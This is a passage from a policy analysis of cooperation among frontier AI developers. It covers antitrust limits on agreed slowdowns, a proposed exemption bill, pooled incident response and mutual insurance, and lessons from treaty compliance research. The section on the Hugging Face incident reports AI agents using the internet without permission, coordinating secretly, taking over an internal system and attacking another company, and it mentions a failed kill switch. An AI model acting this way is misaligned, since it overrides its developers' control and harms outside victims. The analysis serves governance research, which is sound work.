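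Huamani reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Anthropic's later 14-day wait is lawful by this standard if the company decided on it alone. Its conditional offers are harder to defend, because an offer that rivals accept looks like an agreement between competitors. In an earlier essay quoted by Lawfare, for example, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

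The case is at an early stage. In November, the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision doesn't settle whether the companies broke the law.

### The proposed exemption

Congress could remove much of the legal risk. In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. The bill covers six kinds of risk, including theft of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, AI help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI that dangerously improves itself.

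The bill would let companies exchange information and assistance about these risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. They would not have to wait for approval. The notice would stay secret, so customers might not know why a product was late.

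Companies that relied on the exemption would have to prove that all but an "insubstantial" part of their conduct was meant only to reduce a listed risk. This could be difficult, because a developer that agrees to a three-month delay may also save money on computing or protect its lead, and a plaintiff would say that those benefits were the real purpose. Even if the companies proved their case, the Justice Department could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the listed risks overall, perhaps by helping a less careful developer catch up.

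The bill's protection for exchanging information also excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts. The bill does not repeat these exclusions for agreed delays, so the requirement to have no other purpose would have to prevent such abuses. Congress could easily add the exclusions there.

The sponsors' model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange information about cyberattacks. Congress passed it 20 months after the Justice Department and the FTC issued their reassuring statement. Its record suggests that legal protection is not enough to make companies share. The law also protects sharing through the government's automated exchange of cyber threat information, but the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to an official audit. An exemption removes a legal risk of sharing, but the free rider in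 the earlier table would still do better by withholding information.

Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Congress was still negotiating the final version after the November elections, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups 'Urge' Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*. It remained unclear whether that version would include the exemption.

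Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration suspected the companies of trying to protect themselves from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. An exemption that covered only named risks and ended after a few years would answer some of this criticism, though a slowdown agreed by the leading companies could still favor them over their challengers.

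### Guidance instead of an exemption

The Justice Department and the FTC could reassure developers without a new law. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for ideas for a replacement in February 2026, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, was among those that asked the agencies to cover AI safety in the replacement. aicentral reports that the comment period closed in May and that no new guidelines had followed.

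The old guidelines would not have helped much with a slowdown. They offered a "safety zone" to collaborations with no more than 20% of a market, and to joint research if at least three other independent groups could do similar work. The three or four leading AI developers together would probably have exceeded the 20% limit and left fewer than three comparable rivals. The zone also excluded agreements that were illegal *per se*.

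A company can also ask the Justice Department to state in a letter whether it would challenge a plan, or ask the FTC for an opinion. Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, which is too slow when engineers discover a flaw that attackers could already be using. But developers could request a letter in advance for a standing arrangement, as the electricity institute did, and then report each flaw under the arrangement's rules. Neither a letter nor new guidelines would stop private plaintiffs like those in the Buist case from suing.

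Antitrust experts still seem to prefer guidance to a formal exemption. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of unnamed experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted the agencies to explain what is allowed. One thought existing law could handle legitimate cooperation but warned that industries had often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another cited the *Professional Engineers* decision and doubted that agencies could lawfully weigh safety against harm to competition. A third wanted the government to regulate AI directly, arguing that developers had shown they could not be relied on to remove the danger themselves.

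These views are more compatible than they seem. Guidance is probably enough for sharing reports of flaws, where the law is already fairly favourable and the main obstacle is lawyers' caution. It isn't enough for an agreed slowdown, because the agencies can promise not to sue but can't change Supreme Court precedent. Lawfare also suggests that Congress create legal safe harbours for safety cooperation. Direct regulation would avoid the issue, since a developer that delays a model because the law requires it has made no agreement with its rivals.

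### European competition law

An American exemption would not protect developers from EU competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit "technical development". If such an agreement affects competition in the EU, the European Commission can fine a company based anywhere in the world up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

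The law allows restrictive agreements that improve products or promote technical progress if consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is necessary, and enough competition remains. A shared database of attacks could probably meet these conditions. An agreement to slow development would be harder to justify, partly because much of the benefit would go to people who don't buy AI services.

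In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the agreement. The Commission told the companies that some of their technical cooperation, such as standardising the filler neck for the cleaning fluid, raised no concerns. AI developers could similarly agree on a common format for reporting flaws, but they would risk breaking antitrust law if they agreed not to exceed the legal minimum for safety.

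## Pooled incident response and mutual insurance

Antitrust law makes it risky for rivals to agree on a slowdown but leaves them much freer to help one another after an accident. They could share a response team, a standing group of specialists that goes to whichever member needs it. They could also set up mutual insurance, in which members pay part of one another's losses instead of buying cover from an insurance company.

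### Why rivals may share a response team

Neighbouring villages sometimes share a fire engine. Each village rarely needs it, keeping it ready for five villages costs only slightly more than for one, and the crew can charge a village that doesn't contribute.

Suppose four AI developers each have a 10% chance a year of a serious incident, such as a model attacking another company's computers. An incident costs the developer $400 million if it has to improvise a response, and $200 million if a trained team is ready. Maintaining the team costs $40 million a year but would save a single developer only $20 million a year on average, so no developer would maintain one on its own. If the four share a team, each pays $10 million a year and saves $20 million on average.

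A developer that leaves saves its fee of 10 million but loses help worth 20 million. The other three would then pay about 13 million each and still gain overall, so the team would continue. Pooling can therefore attract rivals more easily than limits can, because the team's help is a club good, available only to members, whereas the benefits of restraint are largely a public good, shared by outsiders too.

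The members may want to rescue outsiders anyway, because an uncontained accident could turn the public against the whole industry. They can still make joining worthwhile by charging outsiders more than 100 million per incident, and an outsider in trouble would pay up to 200 million.

The arrangement works less well if incidents are common or happen together. If each of the four developers had an independent 10% chance of needing the team in a given year, two or more would need it in the same year only about 5% of the time. But developers use similar methods and software, so one flaw could affect several at once. Incidents may also be common. According to ITPro, California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control at OpenAI. If many of these needed outside help, one team could not serve several companies.

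### Moral hazard and shared liability

Moral hazard means taking less care because others will bear part of the loss. For example, a driver with full theft insurance may not bother to lock the car.

Suppose the four developers also split the remaining 200 million cost of each incident equally. Each still pays 20 million a year on average, but none faces a bill of 200 million unless all four have an incident in the same year. Now suppose a precaution costs 7 million a year and halves a developer's risk to 5%. A developer that pays for its own incidents saves 10 million by taking the precaution. In the pool it saves only 2.5 million, because the other members get the rest. All four therefore skip the precaution, and each pays an average of 20 million a year instead of the 17 million it would pay if they all took it.

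The pool can prevent this by making each member bear most of its own loss. If a member pays the first 140 million itself and the four members split the other 60 million, the precaution saves that member 7.75 million and is worth taking.

Shared liability can also counter the moral hazard it creates. In the pool that splits everything equally, a member that skips the precaution costs the other three members a combined 7.5 million a year, so they have a reason to inspect it and insist on the precaution. This works only if they can see what it is doing and can raise its fee or expel it.

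A good response team can make developers less careful even if they don't share the costs of incidents. Without the team, a precaution that costs a developer 15 million and halves its risk is worth taking if it saves 20 million. If the team's help reduces that saving to 10 million, the precaution is no longer worth its cost to the developer. Dropping it does little harm if the team protects everyone else as well as it protects the developer, but a lot if the team usually arrives after a hospital's computers have stopped working.

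### The Marine Well Containment Company

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and BP's Macondo well began pouring oil into the Gulf of Mexico. BP had no equipment ready to cap a well about a mile underwater, and engineers did not stop the flow until 15 July.

Six days later, ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell and ConocoPhillips promised to build a containment system that any of them could use. ConocoPhillips put the initial commitment at 1 billion dollars, plus running costs. The four companies set up the non-profit Marine Well Containment Company that December and had temporary equipment ready by February 2011. By the end of March it had ten members, each with an equal share and an equal vote, according to a company presentation (Marine Well Containment Company, 2011). An equal split of 1 billion dollars would come to about 100 million each. BP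 also joined and contributed equipment from its own response.

According to a later presentation by the Marine Well Containment Company, its ten members had drilled 70% of the Gulf's deepwater wells between 2007 and 2009, and outsiders can pay for access one well at a time. Regulation partly explains this participation. The American government had suspended deepwater drilling, and when it lifted the ban it required companies to show that they could contain a blowout before they drilled. ExxonMobil describes the system as a way to allow new permits as well as to protect the Gulf. A company that wanted to drill therefore needed access to this system or a similar one, and some smaller companies used a rival group instead.

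The company held 20 exercises with its members in 2012, according to E&P. The regulator also ordered a full test in very deep water without warning, and the company successfully lowered its capping device to the seabed. But no real blowout seems to have required the system since, so its value in an emergency is unproven.

Claims Journal (2010) reported that Representative Edward Markey called the plan a "positive step" but wanted the companies to spend more on preventing blowouts. His worry was reasonable, but the design limits the moral hazard because members share equipment, not the cost of a spill. BP has put the cost of its own spill at about 65 billion dollars, so even a company that expected quick help would have a strong reason to avoid a blowout.

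### When every reactor owner pays

In 1957, American companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them, so Congress capped their liability in the Price-Anderson Act. Since 1975, the law has also made reactor operators pay for one another's accidents.

A nuclear plant operator must buy about 500 million dollars of private insurance for each site. If the claims from an accident exceed that, every operator in the country may owe up to about 158 million dollars for each reactor it owns, in yearly instalments of no more than about 25 million. A company with ten reactors could owe nearly 1.6 billion dollars because of a mistake at another company's plant. Operators must take part to get a licence. The insurance and the operators' payments would together provide more than 15 billion dollars.

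No accident has yet reached the shared layer. After Three Mile Island, private insurers paid about 71 million dollars in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer. Nobody knows how readily operators would pay for a much larger accident, and the pool might not cover one. The owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, several times what the American pool could provide.

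The charge does not directly reward safety, because a careful operator owes as much per reactor as a careless one. But it gives every operator a financial interest in safety at other plants, including the worst in the country, which helps to explain why operators let engineers from other companies inspect their plants. The cap on liability weakens this incentive, because Congress would have to decide who paid for any damage above it.

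### The conventions that followed Chernobyl

The Soviet Union did not publicly admit the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Governments agreed on two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that September. Each now has more than 120 parties, including the United States, Russia and China.

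Under the notification convention, a state must immediately warn others if an accident could send a significant amount of radiation across a border. Under the assistance convention, a state can ask for help, and the others must promptly say whether they can provide it. They don't have to help, and those that do may help for free or ask for their costs back. Neither convention has an entry fee or penalties for states that break it.

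Governments probably agreed so quickly because these demands were modest. Agreeing to warn and help one another was much easier than agreeing on how to run a reactor. They did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power stations themselves until 1994, even though the Cold War had ended by then.

The record since then is uneven. Japan contacted the IAEA on the day of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, but the agency's head flew to Tokyo a week later to ask for better information. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, probably to Russia's Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied an accident there. The levels in Europe were harmless, so Russia might not have had to report a leak even if Mayak was the source. A state can easily avoid a duty to notify if it also judges whether an accident is serious enough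 to report.

### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents in July 2026 shows how well companies respond without a pool. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What the companies knew and did |
|---|---|
| 26 May | A team at OpenAI notices agents using the internet without permission. |
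| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to a cybersecurity test. They decide that it can continue. |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal system, and takes it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack and says it has told the police. It doesn't know whose model was responsible. |
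| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 20 July | After a new alert, OpenAI compares evidence with Hugging Face and tells it that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

When Hugging Face investigated an AI attack, it first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. Hugging Face used an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI instead. Fortune (2026) later identified the commercial models as Anthropic's.

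OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers, and invited METR and the non-profit Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, starting on 29 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another without permission, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

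METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period that the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators did not assess how OpenAI had handled the incident, so the account of that response comes largely from OpenAI's own report. They admitted that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their wording and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

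A standing pool could probably have shortened the four days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery. It could have asked every member on 16 July to check whether its agents had contacted Hugging Face. It could also have arranged in advance for defenders to use members' models without the usual filters, and sent investigators who did not need an invitation to get access.

Preventing the attack would have been harder. If a pool had required its members to report near misses, outside experts might have reviewed the events of 27 June or 5 July before OpenAI resumed its tests. But the people leading OpenAI's response had not yet realised that the agents were cooperating, and a pool can't act on a danger its members don't recognise. OpenAI is now writing rules for when staff must escalate such warnings and who can stop a test.

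OpenAI was slower to warn another victim, the Australian government, that an OpenAI agent had entered its health statistics portal in June. The company identified the breach in August but did not report it until 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

### What existed by December 2026

Frontier developers do not appear to have a joint incident-response body. SAFA, if it launches, is meant to write rules for reporting incidents, but its reported plans do not include a shared response team or insurance.

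Developers can still act together when a threat is urgent. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it led to an emergency Cryptography Incident Review Group, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and five other technology companies jointly backed American government advice to upgrade encryption, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. But none of these companies had to admit to an accident or pay for a rival's, so their cooperation is weak evidence of whether they would join a pool.

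In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries were creating a direct line to warn each other quickly about serious incidents involving their own models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). By early December, no one had publicly confirmed that the line was working. Neither government seems to have published a definition of a serious incident or a deadline for reporting one. The channel would also depend on developers telling their governments promptly. In July, even with a direct line, the US could not have warned Beijing about OpenAI's agents before OpenAI knew that they were responsible.

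More than two dozen members of the House of Representatives have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran. Lau and colleagues report that it will act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction or attackers compromise them. Its members will use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services to find out what happened and advise Congress. But a caucus has no power to demand documents, and this one does not offer technical help to a company under attack.

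### A pool for AI developers

The four developers in the earlier example could each pay 10 million dollars a year for the shared team. Equal fees might keep smaller companies out. A developer whose incidents cost half as much would save only 10 million a year, the same as its fee, so it would gain nothing by joining. A fee based on revenue or computing power would solve this problem.

Members would also have a duty to notify the team. In October, OpenAI promised Singapore that it would alert those affected as soon as it was "confident" of an incident, but it set no deadline. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, pointed out that some governments want a thorough analysis and others want to know at once. A pool could require a short warning within 24 hours of the first serious suspicion and a thorough analysis later. The duty should cover near misses and outside victims such as Hugging Face. The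 team would keep commercial secrets from the other members.

The shared team would need more access than METR had in July. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. Members could agree to this when they join, before any of them has an incident it might want to hide.

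To share liability, each member could bear the first 140 million of its loss and split the next 60 million with the others, as in the example. A member that reported on time would receive 45 million from its rivals, as well as help that saves it 200 million. If it reported late, it would lose the 45 million. For much larger losses, members could owe a fixed charge like the nuclear operators' 158 million. They should deposit some of the money in advance, because a voluntary pool can't take away the licence of a member that refuses to pay.

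On these figures, the other three members would save money by expelling a careless one once its yearly risk of an incident rose above about 27%. They would lose the 10 million it contributes to the team and, if they are careful themselves, the roughly 2 million a year it contributes to their losses. But they would avoid the 45 million that each of its incidents costs them.

But an expelled developer would no longer have to warn anyone or let the team in. If this made each of its incidents cost the other three an extra 20 million apiece, expulsion would never save them money, however careless the developer was. They would do better to keep it and raise its fee. At a risk of 30%, an extra 11 million a year would cover their additional cost.

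Expulsion makes more sense for a member that hides an incident, refuses to let investigators in or won't pay the higher fee. A member that honestly reports an accident should not be expelled for the accident alone, because other members would learn to hide their own.

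## What studies of treaties show, and whether it carries over to companies

Governments keep most of the promises they make in treaties, but they also choose what to promise, and may promise only what they would have done anyway. This makes it hard for researchers to tell whether treaties change what governments do. A pool of AI developers would have the same problem. If it expelled only the members that hid incidents, it might soon report that every remaining member kept the rules. That record would not show that the pool had made AI safer, because its members would have written the rules and might have promised only what they already did.

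### Easy promises

In the early 1990s, several scholars, including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes, Ronald Mitchell and Oran Young, argued that governments rarely break treaties on purpose. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call them the "managerial school" because they see most breaches as problems to manage rather than offences to punish. In their view, a breach may happen because the treaty is ambiguous, the government lacks the capacity to carry it out, or economic conditions change. For example, a country with too few inspectors may fail to control pollution from its factories, and a fine would leave it with less money to hire more inspectors.

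These scholars prefer technical and financial help, better ways of settling disputes, and transparency. They also doubt that penalties work well between states. A government that retaliates by polluting more harms the countries that kept the treaty as well as the one that broke it, and a minor breach can lead to a long series of reprisals.

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance with treaties is generally good but think it proves little, because governments may avoid treaties that they would have trouble keeping. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. She hears few in either district and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music.

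Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. Deeper cuts bring larger shared gains, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the gains. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

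To apply the same reasoning to an invented AI example, suppose two developers agree to test each new model for *w* extra weeks. The agreement is worth 2*w* million dollars a year to each, but a developer that cheats for a year gains an extra *w*² million before its rival finds out and suspends the agreement. If there is a 10% chance each year that the race will end, a one-year suspension deters cheating only when *w* is below 1.8 weeks. A five-year suspension works up to about 7.4 weeks, and a permanent one up to 18. The developers could therefore keep an agreement on one extra week perfectly with very little enforcement, but that would be no evidence of whether they would keep an agreement on ten.

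Many arms treaties fit this pattern. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, allowed both to increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%, roughly as they had planned. The INF Treaty and the later START agreement required much more, without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was changing so much that the Soviet Union's earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without these treaties. They may be right, but that makes their theory harder to test.

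Trade provides better evidence because the rules became stricter over several decades. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members can stop a ruling only if they all agree to reject it. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper cuts without stronger enforcement. But they concede that changes in technology, prices and political ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

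### Unable or unwilling?

Downs and colleagues look at why governments broke treaty rules, because governments' preference for easy treaties skews a sample of violations less than a sample of treaties. Even if demanding treaties are rare, governments break them more often, so they make up a larger share of violations than of treaties.

Countries violated the Washington Naval Treaty many times. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by about 20%, which is hard to blame on confusion or lack of money. Two American aircraft carriers converted from other ships came to about 36,000 tons, although the limit for such conversions was 33,000. Ambiguity played a part here, because the navy relied on a clause that allowed extra weight for protection against air and submarine attack.

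Under the GATT, European governments subsidised exports of wheat flour and pasta. Domestic producers wanted the help, and few people claimed that the governments had misunderstood the rules. Downs and colleagues suggest that political leaders deliberately keep penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can still cheat when a powerful industry demands it.

Both sides of the debate cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were at least three times the limit and sometimes 30 times. In 1978, governments agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, so that it would not mix with oil. The tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space, yet Mitchell found that compliance was almost perfect. A port inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks, but a discharge in mid-ocean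 may go unseen. Downs and colleagues add that ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Both explanations are probably right, since ports could use the penalty only because inspectors could see the breach.

The capacity argument is weaker for frontier developers than for poor countries, because these companies can afford inspectors and lawyers. But a company with money may still be unable to do what it promised, as the failed kill switch of September 2026 showed. Penalizing that failure might encourage better engineering, while help from other developers might get the switch fixed sooner.

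### What 224 studies found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed decades of research on whether treaties achieve their aims. They searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records, according to Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies that used numerical data to estimate the effects of treaties among more than two countries. They then statistically combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis.

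The studies measured outcomes as different as trade and child labour, so the researchers converted the results to Z-statistics in order to combine them. A Z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. It gives little indication of how large the effect was. For example, a 10% fall in pollution with a standard error of 5% has the same Z-statistic as a 2% fall with a standard error of 1%.

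Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. They found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. They acknowledge that rigorous studies may not exist for some of these treaties, so the finding does not mean that all of them failed.

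The treaty with the worst results was the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the research linked to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. The convention's effect is also hard to measure because nearly every country ratified it within a few years, which left researchers with few similar non-members for comparison.

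The researchers also compared differently designed treaties outside trade and finance. The last column of the table lists explanations for each pattern that, if true, would make it a poor guide for designing a new regime.

| Feature | Finding | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement, such as fines or expulsion | The only design choice linked to better results | Governments may accept penalties in treaties they already intend to keep |
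| Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency | No link to better results | These may help only when a breach has consequences |

Treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to have larger effects, perhaps because large groups weaken the text until everyone can accept it. Members of small groups may also already think alike, as Poirier suggests in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Effects were also larger when studies measured them from signing rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than legal duties do, but a government might also change its policy first and sign afterwards.

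*International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the researchers' published protocol, included a plan to compare enforcement mechanisms, so the finding on enforcement deserves more weight than a pattern noticed by chance. But governments don't choose penalties at random. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of enforcement if governments add penalties mainly to treaties they intend to keep, and understates it if they add them mainly to demanding treaties, as Downs and colleagues would expect.

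The result for transparency doesn't justify giving up inspections. Under the compliance condition described earlier, inspections deter cheating only if detected cheating is penalized, so a comparison that treats transparency and enforcement separately can fail to measure their combined effect.

One plausible explanation for the success of trade treaties is that a country can raise tariffs against one cheat while still trading freely with everyone else. Climate treaties lack this option because no country can withhold a stable climate from a single polluter. A regime that offers AI developers club goods, which can be withheld from individual developers, such as a shared response team, is more like a trade treaty in this respect than a regime that offers only a lower risk of disaster.

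### Does joining change members or select them?

A dispute about the International Monetary Fund (IMF) shows how hard it is to tell whether a commitment changes what countries do. IMF members can formally promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons found that countries that had done so imposed fewer restrictions. Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that much of the difference arose because the IMF encouraged countries to make the promise only when they were ready to keep it. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that had promised with similar ones that had not, and still found that the promise reduced restrictions.

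More recent research on environmental agreements is somewhat more encouraging than the meta-analysis. In *International environment agreements and emissions reduction*, Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari (2026) find that ratifying the Kyoto Protocol reduced carbon dioxide emissions, but the effect of its 2012 extension is unclear. When countries join a treaty in different years, common statistical methods can go wrong because they may use early joiners as the comparison group for later ones, and the paper uses a method designed to avoid this. However, they count ratification by China, which accepted no limit, the same as ratification by countries that accepted one. They also state that every country ratified, although the United States never did. It is therefore hard to attribute the reduction to the limits themselves.

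Böhmelt, in *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness*, asks whether environmental organisations that meet their own goals also improve the environment. They might not, because members can weaken the goals until everyone complies. Using data on six organisations from 2008 to 2018, he finds that countries had less air pollution when the organisations working with them performed better. The result holds when he accounts for countries choosing which organisations to join. But the effect is small: predicted fine-particle pollution is only about 3% lower at the best performance than at the worst.

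Organisations with more practical independence from governments tended to be linked to lower pollution. If the same is true of industry bodies, letting SAFA's staff act without the founding companies' approval may help it achieve more.

Statistical averages can hide how an agreement influences people. According to *Drivers of Compliance with International Human Rights Treaties*, large quantitative studies have mostly found that these treaties have little or no effect, while case studies tend to be more positive because they show how activists use the treaties in their own countries. Employees of an AI developer might similarly quote a public pledge when they object to a rushed release, but a researcher would have to talk to them to find out whether they had.

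Interviews can also suggest that an agreement had little effect. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examined a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad. Four years after governments adopted the code, most interviewees in four rich countries said it had led to no significant change in policy or regulation. People close to a policy may not know all its effects, but they would probably have noticed a major new rule.

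Case studies mislead when researchers choose only famous successes. Suppose 40 treaties include trade penalties and 10 of them succeed, while 20 have no penalties and 5 succeed. The success rate is 25% in both groups, but someone who studied only the 15 successes would find that two-thirds had trade penalties and might conclude that penalties help.

The treaties famous for succeeding may also have dealt with unusually easy problems. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of two decades of research, calls a problem "benign" when the parties want the same thing and more "malign" as their interests diverge. Some researchers classify ozone depletion as benign for European countries. The Montreal Protocol might have worked less well if its members had disagreed about the danger as much as AI developers do.

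### From states to AI developers

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when a nuclear policy would not work for AI, because a failure can serve as a warning. This is a reply to critics, who often say the two technologies are too different to compare. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of nuclear energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one of the reviewed works attributes this to a fear that the plan would preserve American dominance. Chinese developers could object to safety rules written by American developers for the same reason.

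Using treaties to predict what AI developers will do requires stronger assumptions, including that companies, like states, have no common authority to enforce their promises. American developers do have one, since Congress can make safety rules compulsory and courts can punish violations. The poor record of treaties is therefore weak evidence against a national AI law. It is more relevant to a regime that includes both American and Chinese developers, because no single government can enforce the rules on all of them. Each government would also have to act against its own companies, which governments were often reluctant to do in trade disputes.

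The companies that volunteer may differ from the states that do. The countries Von Stein studied tended to join when they were ready to comply, whereas the chemical industry's Responsible Care program attracted companies that polluted more than similar firms. A simple comparison with outsiders will make an AI safety regime look too effective if careful developers join first, and less effective than it is if careless ones join to deflect criticism.

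Another assumption is that developers face similar payoffs to states. Trading partners usually expect to deal with each other for decades, so losing future trade is a serious punishment. A developer that expects a decisive lead in AI may not care about cooperation afterwards. In the testing example, permanent suspension could protect an agreement of up to 18 weeks when the race had a 10% chance of ending each year. The limit falls to 8 weeks if that chance is 20%, and to 2 weeks if it is 50%.

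States may also have agreed more about the danger. Finke writes that President Kennedy reportedly saw at least a one-in-three chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war, and thinks such beliefs helped persuade governments to accept intrusive inspections. According to several works in Hatz's review, AI has had no event like the bombing of Hiroshima that might produce a similar consensus. Even after the attack on Hugging Face, Zuckerberg argued against a joint slowdown.

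The comparison also assumes that others can observe whether a developer keeps its promises. Software is easier to hide than missiles, and anyone with a copy of a trained model can use it without repeating the training. Hatz cites Baker, who argued in a 2023 study that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if governments focused on chips and prepared the methods early. But chips give off no radiation, so undeclared ones are harder to detect than nuclear material.

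The tanker case suggests choosing duties that outsiders can verify. They can check whether a developer has registered its data centres or admitted evaluators, much as port inspectors can check for ballast tanks. A promise to train models carefully is harder to verify, as was the old limit on discharging oil at sea.

AI developers may have less time to deepen a modest first agreement than its supporters often assume. The WTO replaced the GATT in 1995, 47 years after the GATT took effect. AI developers release new models within months, and Finke notes that the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre is 12 months. He also points out that a limit on computing power would not stop progress, because developers would continue to improve their data and methods. Members might therefore have to tighten the limit regularly to keep it as strict as it was at the start.

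Governments can sometimes move faster than the history of trade suggests. According to Hatz, historians of the early nuclear era describe a short period, from 1944 to 1951, when leaders seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed extreme. A crisis could create a similar opportunity for AI, though the Baruch Plan failed even during that period.

The choice of founding members matters more when time is short. Downs and colleagues suggest that a regime could admit only states that will rarely have to break its rules, so that members can set and enforce more demanding rules. This could work for precautions where each developer that adopts them adds some benefit, but not for a precaution that works only if every developer adopts it.

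## Which AI developers have joined, and what they have kept

The AI agreements brokered since 2023 have mostly attracted well-known companies with undemanding terms, rather than admitting only developers that would comply with strict rules. Of the agreements in the table, only the European Union's Code of Practice is backed by a law.

| Regime | Companies that joined | Notable absentees | Main duties | Checks | Sanctions |
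|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | xAI, Chinese developers | Test models for dangers, protect them from theft, share information about risks | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Publish a safety framework and stop if risks exceed the company's own limits | Public disclosure | None |
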